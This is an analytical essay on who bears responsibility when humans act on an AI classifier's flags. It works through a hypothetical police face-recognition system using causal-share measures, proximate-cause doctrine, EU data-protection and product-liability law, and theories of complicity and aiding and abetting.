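Douer and Meyer worry about humans whom organisations add to a process only to satisfy a rule. They cite an operator who sits alone in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light goes on. He authorises every shot, but he knows only that the light is on. They expect something similar under the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. An institution can comply by employing someone to make the decision, but that person will mostly rely on the system and may face undeserved legal liability for the result.

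But the score does not show why someone's share is low. An officer who follows every flag has a share of 0 whether she has good evidence that the classifier is better than she is, has only three seconds per traveller, or is not paying attention. Comparing her share with the one calculated for a rational officer in her position helps explain it. If even a rational officer would add almost nothing, the police force has designed a post that cannot provide much of a check on the classifier, and should not present it as one. If a rational officer would have a share of 0.5, this officer is failing to use information that she has.

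The calculated share depends on which options the modeller includes, as an example from an Israeli dairy shows. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studied the alerts that tell an operator when a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. About once a month, a faulty sensor on one of the 30 tanks sends a false alert, and if the operator believes it, he pumps detergent into the milk.

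An estimated 99.975% of alerts are correct. Operators said they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time, but even when an operator suspects a false alert, there is a 99.8% chance that the tank is empty. Cleaning a tank that still holds milk wastes about 5,040 shekels on average, while leaving the control room to check an empty one costs 750. The cheapest policy is therefore to obey every alert without checking, so the operator's causal share is zero.

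Five people at the dairy then judged a scenario in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank that his supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. A control-room operator thought the operator in the scenario bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker held him fully responsible. Douer and colleagues compare this to a known bias towards blaming people rather than their circumstances, though they call the responses anecdotal.

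The supervisor had a reason, however, since the operator could have called him. The calculation includes only two responses to an alert, cleaning the tank or walking over to inspect it. A phone call might have taken almost no effort and saved the milk. If the model included a call, obeying every alert might no longer be the best policy, and the operator's share might no longer be zero.

Larger studies also find that onlookers still hold the human responsible. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) blamed a human more than an AI system even when both made the same decision. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 as the AI's involvement grew, but this was still far from the bottom of the seven-point scale.

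### Fatigue and job descriptions

The original formula assumes that the human, the machine and the cases they handle stay statistically the same over time, but an officer may be worse at recognising faces at the end of a night shift than at the start. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) models decisions that unfold while conditions change. It replaces the static calculation with causation strength, a measure of how strongly one thing brings about another.

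Saad and Meyer found that a machine needs high sensitivity to have much influence on a human, but that even a very sensitive machine is unlikely to sway a human who is also highly sensitive. Because major influence requires particular combinations of the two, a human's share can change sharply when fatigue reduces her ability. Saad and Meyer call this a "Responsibility Cliff". A share that the police measured with rested officers may not apply to tired officers at four in the morning.

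How the human's job is described can matter too. In the original model, a human who must approve each action has the same share as one who can only stop it, as long as both have the same information and the same final say. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, tested the effect of the machine's role with 400 participants. People tended to contribute less when they supervised a machine that made the decisions than when the machine advised them. A police force that tells officers to "supervise" the classifier may get less judgement from them than one that tells them to decide.

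### An average share and a single detention

Douer and Meyer say their model describes human involvement and does not prescribe it. Because their scores are averages over many cases, Douer and Meyer leave evaluating responsibility for a single past event to future work. They suggest the scores could help in legal procedures by identifying people who face blame although they contributed little. The scores seem reasonable as evidence about a job, but much weaker as evidence about what one officer did on one night.

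A high share is not a reason for blame either. The officer who finds the ten wanted people the classifier missed adds a great deal, and she deserves credit for nearly all of it. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* criticises other methods of dividing responsibility for blaming people disproportionately when they contribute more to an outcome.

Suppose the officer with a share of 0.48 detains two innocent men. She detains the first because the classifier flagged him, without looking at his face. The classifier did not flag the second, but she detains him because she thinks he looks nervous. Her share is 0.48 in both cases, although detaining the second man was entirely her idea.

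## Proximate cause: does the human decision cut off the suppliers?

If the innocent traveller sues, the court has to decide which of the many factual causes of his detention were proximate causes, meaning those the law treats as close enough to the harm that someone can be liable for them. The software company will probably argue that its flag was not a proximate cause, because an officer made her own decision to detain him after the software flagged him. If the court accepts that argument, it would also protect the data broker and everyone else who contributed before the officer's decision.

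### Why the law selects among causes

But-for causation has no natural stopping point. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child conceived as a result later murders someone. The victim would be alive if the doctor had been more careful, but the doctor is not responsible for the murder. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a text for American law students, has a less extreme example. A driver carelessly backs into a surgeon's car, the surgeon has to wait for a taxi, and her patient dies under an intern's care. The driver clearly owes her for the damage to the car, but it is much less clear that he should be held responsible for the patient's death.

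Similarly, suppose the police release the traveller in the morning, he takes a later train than he had planned, and it derails. The flag is a but-for cause of his injuries, yet nobody would think of suing the software company for them.

The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports a dispute over whether proximate cause is a matter of causal fact or of policy. It finds no crisp definition of the term, only "bromides" that do not all mean the same thing. Some theorists would drop the causal language. One proposal, which the 2005 entry credits to Richard Posner, is to hold responsible whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. At the station that might be the official who set the threshold, although working out the cheapest threshold requires judging how bad each kind of error is.

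### Foreseeability and the scope of the risk

Courts mostly use two tests. Under the foreseeability test, a defendant is liable only if a reasonable person in their position would have expected this kind of harm. The scope-of-risk test comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often consult but do not have to follow. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. Open Casebook explains that the Restatement uses the term "scope of liability" because "proximate cause" is misleading. Courts often hold someone liable who was not the closest to the injury in space or time.

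To apply section 29 to the software company, we first have to say what the company did wrong. Suppose it sold the classifier without telling the police its error rates. That was careless because officers who don't know how often flags are wrong will probably detain innocent people. The traveller's night in a cell is therefore the kind of harm that made withholding the error rates careless, but the derailment is not, because disclosing them would not have made the train any safer.

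The two tests usually give the same result, because the risks that make conduct careless are mostly foreseeable. They can give different results when someone breaks a rule meant to prevent a different harm. Suppose the data broker keeps photographs for longer than a privacy rule allows, and one of them produces a false flag. The arrest may have been foreseeable, but if the rule only protects privacy, wrongful arrest is not one of the risks that made keeping the photograph wrong. The traveller would need to show that the broker was also careless about accuracy, for example because the photograph was too old to be reliable.

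### The supplier's defence

The company's argument relies on the idea of an intervening act, a later human act that may cut the legal link between an earlier cause and the harm. Hart and Honoré gave the idea its best-known form. Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law*, a guide for students, explains it with a fire. A fire needs oxygen, something to burn and a dropped match, but we call only the match the cause, because the other two are a normal part of the background. On Hart and Honoré's view, a third party's act breaks the chain only if it is "free, voluntary and informed". The company can use this to construct a short argument:

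1. A free, informed and deliberate act by another person cuts the legal link between earlier causes and the harm.
2. The officer's decision to detain the traveller was such an act.
3. Therefore the software company is not a proximate cause of his detention.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The argument also has some moral appeal, since it treats the officer as someone who makes decisions rather than as part of a machine.

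The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions under which a later human act breaks the chain in English and American law. The person must act after the defendant, move of her own will, be a responsible adult and make a significant difference to the harm. An officer at the barrier easily meets these. She must also meet three more demanding conditions:

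- **Independence:** the defendant did not supply her motive for acting.
- **Culpability:** she intended the harm or, in some cases, was reckless about it. Mere negligence is not enough.
- **Freedom from pressure:** she did not act because of threats, natural necessity or a legal duty.

### Four officers

Suppose the company told an officer that one flag in 100 is wrong, when the true figure is one in three. She compares the traveller's face with the photograph, sees some resemblance and detains him. Her act is deliberate but not informed, because the company gave her the wrong figure. According to the Stanford entry from 2005, it is natural to say that people who deceive others into acting have caused them to act. An honest mistake by the company is less serious than deceit, but it leaves the officer equally misinformed.

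Another officer knows the true figure, but her sergeant allows ten seconds per traveller and has ordered her to detain anyone she cannot rule out in that time. She is careless at most, and perhaps not even that. If the order legally binds her, her decision also fails the condition about pressure. The company could try to blame the sergeant instead, but he too is probably no worse than negligent.

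The company has a better case against an officer at the busier station, where about 85% of flags are wrong. She is reckless, because she has read the figures and still detains everyone the classifier flags without checking further. But the flag is her only reason for detaining the traveller, so it is doubtful that she acted independently of the company. Its lawyers could reply that a flag gives her information, not a motive like a bribe or a grudge. If a court accepted that distinction, her recklessness might be enough to break the chain of causation.

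The suppliers' defence works best when the officer dislikes the traveller and needs a flag only to get her sergeant's approval. The flag is still a but-for cause, but she has her own motive, knows what she is doing and intends to lock up a man she has no grounds to suspect.

| Officer | Informed? | Independent motive? | Highly culpable? | Does her act break the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled about error rates | No | No | No | No |
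| Hurried by her sergeant | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Knows most flags are wrong | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Possibly |
| Uses the flag as cover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

If an officer uses the classifier as the company hoped, her decision would not break the chain of causation, because she acts in good faith on the classifier's flag. The company has a good defence mainly when she abuses the classifier.

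### Careless reliance that a supplier can foresee

American law has also moved away from the first premise. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, illustrate the change with a train engineer who neglects to sound his horn at a crossing. Another driver carelessly bumps the victim's stationary car onto the tracks, and the train hits it. The horn would have made the victim alert enough to set his brake. Under an older approach, the engineer escaped liability because the other driver's carelessness came later. Section 34 of the Restatement rejects this approach and applies the scope-of-risk test even when someone else's independent act is also a factual cause. Both the engineer and the driver can therefore be liable, and a jury divides the damages between them by percentage.

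Careless reliance on a classifier fits this pattern. If a company sells a tool to busy officers, some of them will trust it too much, which is one of the main reasons to build and describe it carefully. It would be odd to excuse the company because of carelessness it should have guarded against.

In a rescuer's suit against a cab company, the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) records a lower court's view that even an intentional or criminal act does not break the causal chain if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the scope of the foreseeable risks. On that view, a supplier might be liable even when an officer uses its system's flags as cover, if it had good reason to expect such abuse. Goldberg and Zipursky's example of a malicious train engineer shows where the Restatement would cut off liability. A badly made car stalls on the tracks, and the engineer has plenty of time to brake but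 runs it down out of spite. The car's manufacturer is not liable for the death, because the attack was as unpredictable as a sinkhole opening under the car. Abuse by an officer with a grudge is easier to foresee, particularly in a police force with a history of complaints.

Goldberg and Zipursky think the Restatement goes too far. They argue that it presents a recommended rule as a description of existing law, while courts hold people liable for enabling another's wrong only on limited grounds. By the Restatement's logic, someone who co-signs a car loan for a friend prone to road rage could be liable for the friend's next collision. An Illinois court rejected a similar claim, and a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a manufacturer whose fertiliser went into a terrorist's bomb. Such decisions rest on the general principle that people have no duty to stop others from causing harm.

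This is a serious problem for the traveller, since a court could dismiss his claim for lack of a duty before it gets to proximate cause. But the comparison with fertiliser is weak. A bomber uses fertiliser in a way its manufacturer never intended, whereas an officer who detains a flagged traveller is using the classifier for what the police bought it to do, and the flag identifies the person she detains. The wording of section 34 is a further obstacle because it concerns physical harm, and so fits a traveller whose arm the police break during the arrest better than one who only loses a night's freedom.

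### Does better human review protect the supplier?

Suppose the police give officers ten minutes per flag and access to identity records, and this review catches 40 of the 45 false flags. Only five innocent people are detained, so the company faces five possible claims instead of 45. The review benefits the company, but it benefits the 40 people who avoid detention even more.

Good review less clearly strengthens the company's defence against the remaining five. If the officer checked everything and still made a reasonable mistake, she was not culpable, and her decision doesn't break the chain of causation. If she was careless despite the time she had, she was still only negligent. The company can argue that it did not foresee carelessness under such good conditions, and this may persuade a court that the harm was outside the risk. But a false flag that survives a careful check may well come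 from a flaw that no officer could detect, such as a wrong name attached to a photograph in the broker's records, in which case the review gives the company no excuse.

A supplier therefore has a reason to want good review, but also a reason to want review that only looks good. A contract can require "human verification of every flag" even if everyone knows that officers have ten seconds to do it. If courts look only at the contract, the company gets a defence just by including that clause. Courts should ask what officers actually do, and what the company knew or should have found out about it.

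### "Investigative lead only"

The company may also print a warning on every flag, such as "investigative lead only". This could help the company by better informing the officer's decision, making her careless reliance less foreseeable, and showing that the company took reasonable care. Whether it does any of these depends on what the warning tells her and what she can do in response.

Medicine has the most developed rule on this. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most American states accept in some form, the manufacturer of a prescription drug usually fulfils its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor rather than each patient. The doctor has the training to understand the warning, knows the patient's history and can decide against the drug. The doctrine does not protect a manufacturer whose warning was inadequate, and it concerns only the duty to warn, so it is no defence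 to a claim that a batch was contaminated. Courts have made an exception for some mass vaccination programmes, in which no doctor weighs the risks for each patient. In those programmes, the manufacturer may have to make sure the warning reaches patients themselves.

An officer is like the doctor in that the traveller can't be detained unless she decides to detain him. But she has usually never seen him before, and perhaps only the company understands the score. An officer who reads "Investigative lead only" learns not to rely on the flag alone, but not how often flags are wrong or what else to check. A warning that one flag in three at her station is wrong, and that she should see an identity document before detaining anyone, would be closer to what a doctor gets. Even this warning would fail if she had only ten seconds to decide, because she would have no real choice, like a nurse at a mass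 vaccination with a queue in front of her.

A warning can also fail to protect a company that knows users ignore it. If the software's logs show that officers detain 98% of flagged travellers within a minute, the company can no longer say that it expected them to investigate. It might have to change the product, for instance by requiring an officer to enter a second piece of evidence before filing a detention. The law of negligence also considers what a defendant had reason to know, because a company could otherwise avoid this duty by never reading the logs.

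Warnings can still count. If the company explains the error rates, trains the officers and has no sign of trouble, an officer who ignores all this bears much more of the responsibility. The company may then have taken reasonable care, in which case the negligence claim against it fails and it doesn't need to argue that the officer's decision was an intervening act.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

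The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a different conclusion in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) about a supplier that said it only provided information. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

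The case turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The Court reached its result in three steps:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling.
3. The score affected OQ significantly, because lenders drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a score that was too low led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

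Calculating the score was therefore an automated decision, even though a bank still had to act on it. The Court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have the information to give her one. Scoring of this kind is now unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies and safeguards, such as the chance to contest the decision, are in place.

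This nearly reverses the supplier's defence. The less a bank adds to the score, the more clearly the scoring company has made the decision. Douer and Meyer's measure would divide their contributions the same way. The Court relied on the German court's description of how heavily lenders rely on scores, according to the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023). A scoring company whose customers often disagreed with its scores might get a different result.

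The judgment interprets data protection law and does not decide who pays compensation when a score is wrong. Police work also mostly comes under a separate EU directive on data in criminal matters, so a court could not simply apply Article 22 of the Regulation to the station. But the judgment's reasoning carries over quite naturally to the traveller's case. If officers detain almost everyone the classifier flags, the traveller needs an explanation from whoever produced the flag, because the officer may have none to give.

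### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, so there are no court decisions on classifiers under the directive yet.

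Several of its provisions would weaken the company's position considerably:

- Article 13 does not allow a court to reduce or reject the manufacturer's liability because a third party's act or omission also caused the damage. The officer is such a third party. A court may reduce liability if the injured person was at fault.
- Article 15 prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit its liability to the injured person. A licence that says "investigative lead only" cannot take away the traveller's claim.
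- Articles 9 and 10 help with proof. A manufacturer may have to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

Article 13 doesn't abolish proximate cause. It applies when the defect and another person's act both caused the damage, and the claimant normally has to prove that the defect was a cause. A national court might still find that an officer who used the flag as a pretext was the only legal cause. But when the officer's reliance on the flag was ordinary carelessness, the company can do little under the article to argue that the officer's decision cuts off its liability.

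Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration. A tired officer who clicks through flags seems a close parallel.

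Other suppliers may be liable too. The recitals exclude information as such, so a data broker that sells a list of names has probably not sold a product. But they treat the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component of that system. A broker whose live data feed keeps the classifier running might therefore count as a component manufacturer. The distinction between software and information could also complicate a claim over the classifier itself, because the traveller is harmed by false information that the software produced.

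The traveller's biggest problem is the list of damage in Article 6 of the directive, which covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under the recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. A night in a cell is not on the list, so unless the traveller was injured or became ill as a result, he has no claim under the directive, even if the classifier was plainly defective.

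A passenger attacked by a wanted man whom the classifier failed to flag could be in a better position than the innocent man in the cell. The directive covers his kind of injury, and Article 7 requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The attacker's crime would not reduce the company's liability under Article 13. The passenger would still have to show a defect. That would not be easy, because a classifier that misses one wanted person in ten may be as safe as the public can expect. But the directive at least gives him a route to compensation, while the innocent man has to look for one in national law.

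In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove in national courts, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The traveller might not have gained much from it. The proposal's recitals excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human then assessed it and acted, on the grounds that the damage could be traced to the human and causation was no harder to prove than usual. But when the advice misled the officer, tracing the detention to her doesn't show that the company was at fault. To show that, the traveller still has to find out why the classifier flagged him.

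## Facilitation: helping another do harm by informing them

The traveller's claims against the software company depend on the company's own carelessness or on a defect in its product. A supplier can also be responsible for helping someone else do wrong. Suppose the chief of police adds 20 peaceful protesters to the list of wanted people. The classifier picks them out at the barrier, and officers detain them despite knowing they have no lawful grounds. The officers do the harm, and the company facilitates it, which means it makes the harm easier to do.

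Other people at the station are involved in different ways. A ticket inspector who watches and does nothing allows the detentions. The chief induces the detentions, because the officers would have left the protesters alone if he had not put them on the list. A company engineer who sits in the control room and helps the police choose whom to stop takes part jointly. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, would call this engineer a co-principal, who bears full responsibility for the wrong together with the officers. They reserve "complicity" for a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to someone else's wrong. Involvement that contributes nothing, such as pardoning a wrong wholly in the past, is less than complicity.

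How far the company is responsible may depend on what its sales manager knows. The manager may have seen the list and recognised the names. Or the manager may have read in the newspaper that this police force detains protesters, and decided not to ask. Or the manager may not know that the list contains anyone except suspected criminals.

### Does a helper have to make a difference?

The philosopher Christopher Kutz questions two assumptions most people make, that they answer for a harm only if they made a difference to it and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. His reason, according to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a write-up of one of his talks, is that groups can do very serious harm while each member truthfully denies having made a difference. Hundreds of planes firebombed Dresden, and the city would probably have burned just the same with one plane fewer.

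In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz bases responsibility on participation instead. You are accountable for a wrong others do if you intentionally take part in it, whatever difference your part makes. This requires a participatory intention, an intention to do your share of something a group does together. An engineer who retunes the classifier so that the police can recognise protesters in masks has such an intention. She is accountable for the detentions even if the officers would have caught all 20 protesters without her.

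Kutz also describes two partners who plan to rob a bank. One recruits a driver, who knows there will be a robbery but not that the target is a bank. The other buys a shotgun from a dealer who should have checked the partner's police record but did not. The driver intends to take part in the robbery but the dealer does not, so Kutz's principle does not make the dealer accountable for it, although his gun made it possible. The manager who decides not to ask about the list resembles the dealer. Even the manager who has seen the list may regard herself as only selling software.

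Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, still requires both principals and accomplices to make a difference to the world, but accomplices do so through what principals do. If you pay a hitman and he shoots your enemy, you have caused the death, but only he is the killer, because killing someone means causing their death other than by contributing to someone else's killing. The same is true of torture, and probably of detaining people. The company cannot detain a protester through an officer, but it can be an accomplice when she detains him.

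Gardner follows English law in requiring that assistance actually assist. If the officer recognised a protester's face before she looked at the screen, the flag did not help her, and the company at most attempted to assist. Kutz could still hold the engineer accountable. Gardner does not, however, require the help to be necessary. Someone who lends a burglar tools is an accomplice if the burglar breaks in with them, even if the burglar could have broken in without them.

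Gardner also thinks that failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice, depending partly on how well placed they were to prevent it. A company that runs the classifier on its own servers could switch it off the same day it learns about the protesters, while a company that sold the program on a disc could do little.

### Lepora and Goodin's factors

In their longer treatment, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz confuses participating with contributing. If you give money to a Boy Scout at your door for his troop's project, you contribute to the project without joining the troop. They set three minimum conditions for complicity. A person must contribute voluntarily, know that the act contributes to what someone else is doing, and know that the other person is doing wrong. Culpable ignorance can replace either kind of knowledge, and the contributor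 need not share the wrongdoer's purpose.

The manager who has seen the list meets all three conditions. The one who read the newspaper could and should have asked, so her ignorance probably does not protect her. The third manager is complicit only if a reasonable seller would have checked. For Lepora and Goodin, a person who meets the conditions has a case to answer, which is much like being answerable in Duff's sense. She may still have a good defence.

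The amount of blame then depends on four factors, some of which have several components:

| Factor | Component | At the station |
|---|---|---|
| Badness | How bad the main wrong is | Officers lock up people they have no grounds to hold |
| Responsibility | Voluntariness | Whether anyone forced the company to supply the police |
| | Knowledge of contributing | Whether it knows that officers act on its flags |
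| | Knowledge of the wrong | Whether it knows that protesters are on the list |
| Contribution | Centrality | How likely it is that a detention will depend on a flag |
| | Proximity | How many decisions come between the flag and the cell |
| | Reversibility | Whether anyone can still withdraw the flag |
| | Timing | Whether the help comes before, during or after the wrong |
| | Planning role | Whether the company helped choose the targets or only followed a specification |
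| | Responsiveness | Whether it adapts the software when protesters start wearing masks |
| Shared purpose | How far the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants | Whether it wants to stop the protests or only to be paid |

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an essay that applies the framework to technology, gives it as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

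If responsibility is zero, so is blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is therefore complicit but blameless. A company with no interest in stopping protests can still deserve blame, because shared purpose is not a factor in the first product.

Taken literally, the formula adds as much blame for sharing the purpose of a petty wrong as for sharing the purpose of a massacre, because its second product leaves out badness. Its factors also have no units. The formula works better as a checklist, which is roughly how it is seen by the reviewer in *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, who calls the framework "a bit clunky" but expects it to help people think through their own predicament.

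Lepora and Goodin calculate centrality by listing the ways the wrong might happen, assigning each a probability, and adding up the probabilities of those in which the helper's act is necessary. If a flag is the only thing that would lead to a protester's detention in 60% of the possible cases, an informant's tip in 30%, and an officer's memory in 10%, the flag's centrality is 0.6.

Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, centrality depends on what people could have expected beforehand. Lepora and Goodin prefer this because morality is supposed to guide people when they act. If the harm turns out to have resulted from the tip and not the flag, the flag's centrality is still 0.6, although Gardner would say that the company did not help at all.

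### The developer, the vendor and the analyst

Suppose the company's classifier uses a face-matching method that a university researcher published. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* describes such a researcher as a contributor to later harm who may deserve no blame. Many other people's choices come between her method and the barrier, she had no part in the plan, and she may never have heard of this police force. She also isn't a participant in Kutz's sense. Gardner could count her as a remote contributor, but she may have a good justification if most people use the method well.

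The same essay judges consultants much more harshly if they customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people, classing them as co-principals. That seems right for the tracking, which the consultants help to carry out, but less so for any arrests that follow, since on Gardner's account they can only be accomplices to those. A vendor that sells the police a standard product is even further removed from the harm. Lepora and Goodin would call it complicit once it knows about the protesters, while Kutz would need some sign that it had joined in, such as the work on masks.

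A police analyst who checks each flag before it reaches the officers at the barrier is closest to the harm. She knows that the people on her screen are protesters, and she checks flags as part of a joint operation, so Kutz would hold her accountable even if a colleague would have confirmed the same flags. Gardner would consider her an accomplice if her confirmations actually help the officers.

She may still deserve less blame than the vendor. If her superiors threatened to dismiss her, she acted less voluntarily than the vendor, which was free to turn down the contract. In Lepora and Goodin's example, Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Sam is more to blame, even though Jim does the worse thing. Being closer to the harm raises one component of the contribution factor, but a difference in responsibility can easily outweigh that increase.

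### When the officer is deceived

All three accounts start with a wrongdoer who gets help from someone else. But an officer who detains an innocent traveller usually believes the traveller is wanted. Suppose an employee of the data broker has a grudge against the traveller and attaches his photograph to a wanted man's record. The classifier flags the traveller, and the officer detains him after a careful check.

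It would be strange to call the employee a mere accomplice, and criminal law has a doctrine for such cases, known as innocent agency. A doctor who hands a nurse a syringe of poison and tells her it is medicine is guilty of murder as a principal. The argument for treating the employee in the same way runs as follows:

1. An accomplice helps someone else to commit a wrong.
2. The officer commits no wrong, because she reasonably believes what the employee led her to believe.
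3. The employee intends the detention and brings it about through her.
4. He is therefore the principal wrongdoer.

Gardner's account of killing complicates this, because he thinks someone can kill by accident and without fault. On his account, the nurse is the killer and the doctor is not. This does little to excuse the doctor, because he still causes the death, and causing a death can be a wrong in itself. By the same reasoning, the officer is the one who detains the traveller, while the employee commits the wrong of having an innocent man detained. Lepora and Goodin's distinction between a bad act and a blameworthy person leads to a similar view of who is to blame.

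The House of Lords decided a very similar case in *Martin v Watson* (1995). A woman falsely told police that her neighbour had exposed himself to her, and they arrested and charged him. When he sued her for malicious prosecution, she argued that the police had brought the case. The Lords held that she could count as the prosecutor, because only she knew whether her story was true and the officer could not really judge it for himself. An officer who receives a classifier's score often cannot judge it for himself either. But the neighbour also had to prove malice, and a supplier who makes a mistake does not act with malice.

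So the argument does not extend to a supplier who was only careless. Suppose the broker's employee mixes up two photographs by accident. Innocent agency attributes the officer's act to a supplier because he planned it, and nobody planned this detention. If the officer's mistake was reasonable, the employee is not complicit through culpable ignorance either, because she did no wrong that he should have known about. He is responsible only for his own negligence, even though the traveller suffers the same detention.

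Suppliers who suspect a problem are harder to classify. American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if he believes it is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A broker who thinks thousands of photographs are probably mismatched, and cancels a check so that nobody can prove it, is much more like the employee with a grudge than the one who made a mistake.

Any company that has measured its error rates knows that officers will detain some innocent people, but that knowledge alone does not make it a principal. If the company tells the officer that one flag in three is wrong, she knows as much about the risk as it does, and it is not deceiving her. If it hides the figure, the innocent-agent argument becomes more plausible, although the company still does not want any particular innocent person detained.

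### "Another vendor would have sold it"

The company may say that its sale made no difference because a competitor would have supplied a similar classifier. Gardner discusses this as the arms dealer's defence, which holds that if one dealer gives up the trade, others will sell the same weapons to the same buyers.

Gardner replies that the dealer is not entitled to look only at the total. He has to justify his own deals in a way that he doesn't have to justify his competitors'. His sales prevent some of theirs, but he can use that as a justification only if preventing them was his reason for selling, and most arms dealers sell for money.

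Suppose the competitor's classifier has a false alarm rate of 10%. It would flag 90 innocent people in every 1,000 travellers, where the company's flags 45. Under Gardner's test, the company has a justification if it sells to the police to spare the other 45, but not if it learns of the comparison only after the sale. Those 45 people benefit either way, so a regulator deciding whether to permit the sale could reasonably ignore the company's motive, but the motive does matter when the company asks to be excused.

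Even a good justification may not make the help innocent. In *The Tortured Patient*, Lepora and Millum consider doctors whose patients are victims of torture. Treating them may assist the torturers, but refusing may abandon people who need care. They argue that complicity is wrong on its face but that other considerations can outweigh this, so a doctor should sometimes be complicit. Similarly, a vendor that sells the police a better classifier may be doing the right thing overall and still owe an explanation to people harmed by the classifier's flags.

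The defence would also excuse too many people. If five companies could each have supplied the police, each could excuse itself by citing the other four, just as the software company and the informant could cite each other under the but-for test. Under the NESS test, the actual sale would still count as a cause of the detentions that followed.

The claim that a vendor is replaceable is also sometimes false. Few companies may be able to build a system for a particular army or police force, and finding another one may take years. A vendor that charges more because nobody else can do the work has little basis for claiming to be replaceable.

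### Aiding and abetting in international law

Courts usually require more than these moral accounts do before holding a helper responsible, because a helper can face severe penalties. An English statute of 1861 lets courts try and punish someone who aids a serious crime as if that person had committed it. In *Against Accomplice Liability*, Kaiserman (2021) opposes this kind of rule, which makes a helper guilty of a crime whose definition they haven't met.

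The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences, so it could prosecute the company's managers but not the company. Article 25(3)(c) of the Statute covers people who assist a crime, including by providing the means, but only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A manager who sells software to make money will argue that she did not have this purpose.

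Article 25(3)(d) covers any other intentional contribution to a crime by a group with a common purpose. The helper must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. A seller who knows this could therefore be guilty even if he does not care what the customer does. In 2014, the Court convicted the militia leader Germain Katanga under this provision, partly because he helped fighters obtain weapons for an attack on a Congolese village.

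International tribunals have drawn on customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, to define aiding and abetting. Under their usual test, the help must have a substantial effect on the crime, and the helper must know that it assists the crime. After the Second World War, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the SS with the poison gas Zyklon B. The gas was an ordinary pesticide, but the prosecution argued that Tesch knew the SS was using it to kill people.

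Appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia disagreed about whether knowingly helping with a crime is enough to convict someone of aiding it. In 2013, one panel acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who had sent supplies to Bosnian Serb forces, because the help was not "specifically directed" at their crimes. A different panel rejected that requirement a year later. The requirement matters to suppliers of armies, since almost anything an army uses to commit crimes is also useful for lawful fighting.

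An ordinary supplier of decision support does not meet these tests. Jailing an innocent traveller for a night is not an international crime. A commander who honestly mistakes a civilian building for a military target usually lacks the intent that a war crime requires, so there may be no crime for the supplier to aid. A supplier can also know that its tool makes mistakes without knowing that a customer intends to commit crimes with it.

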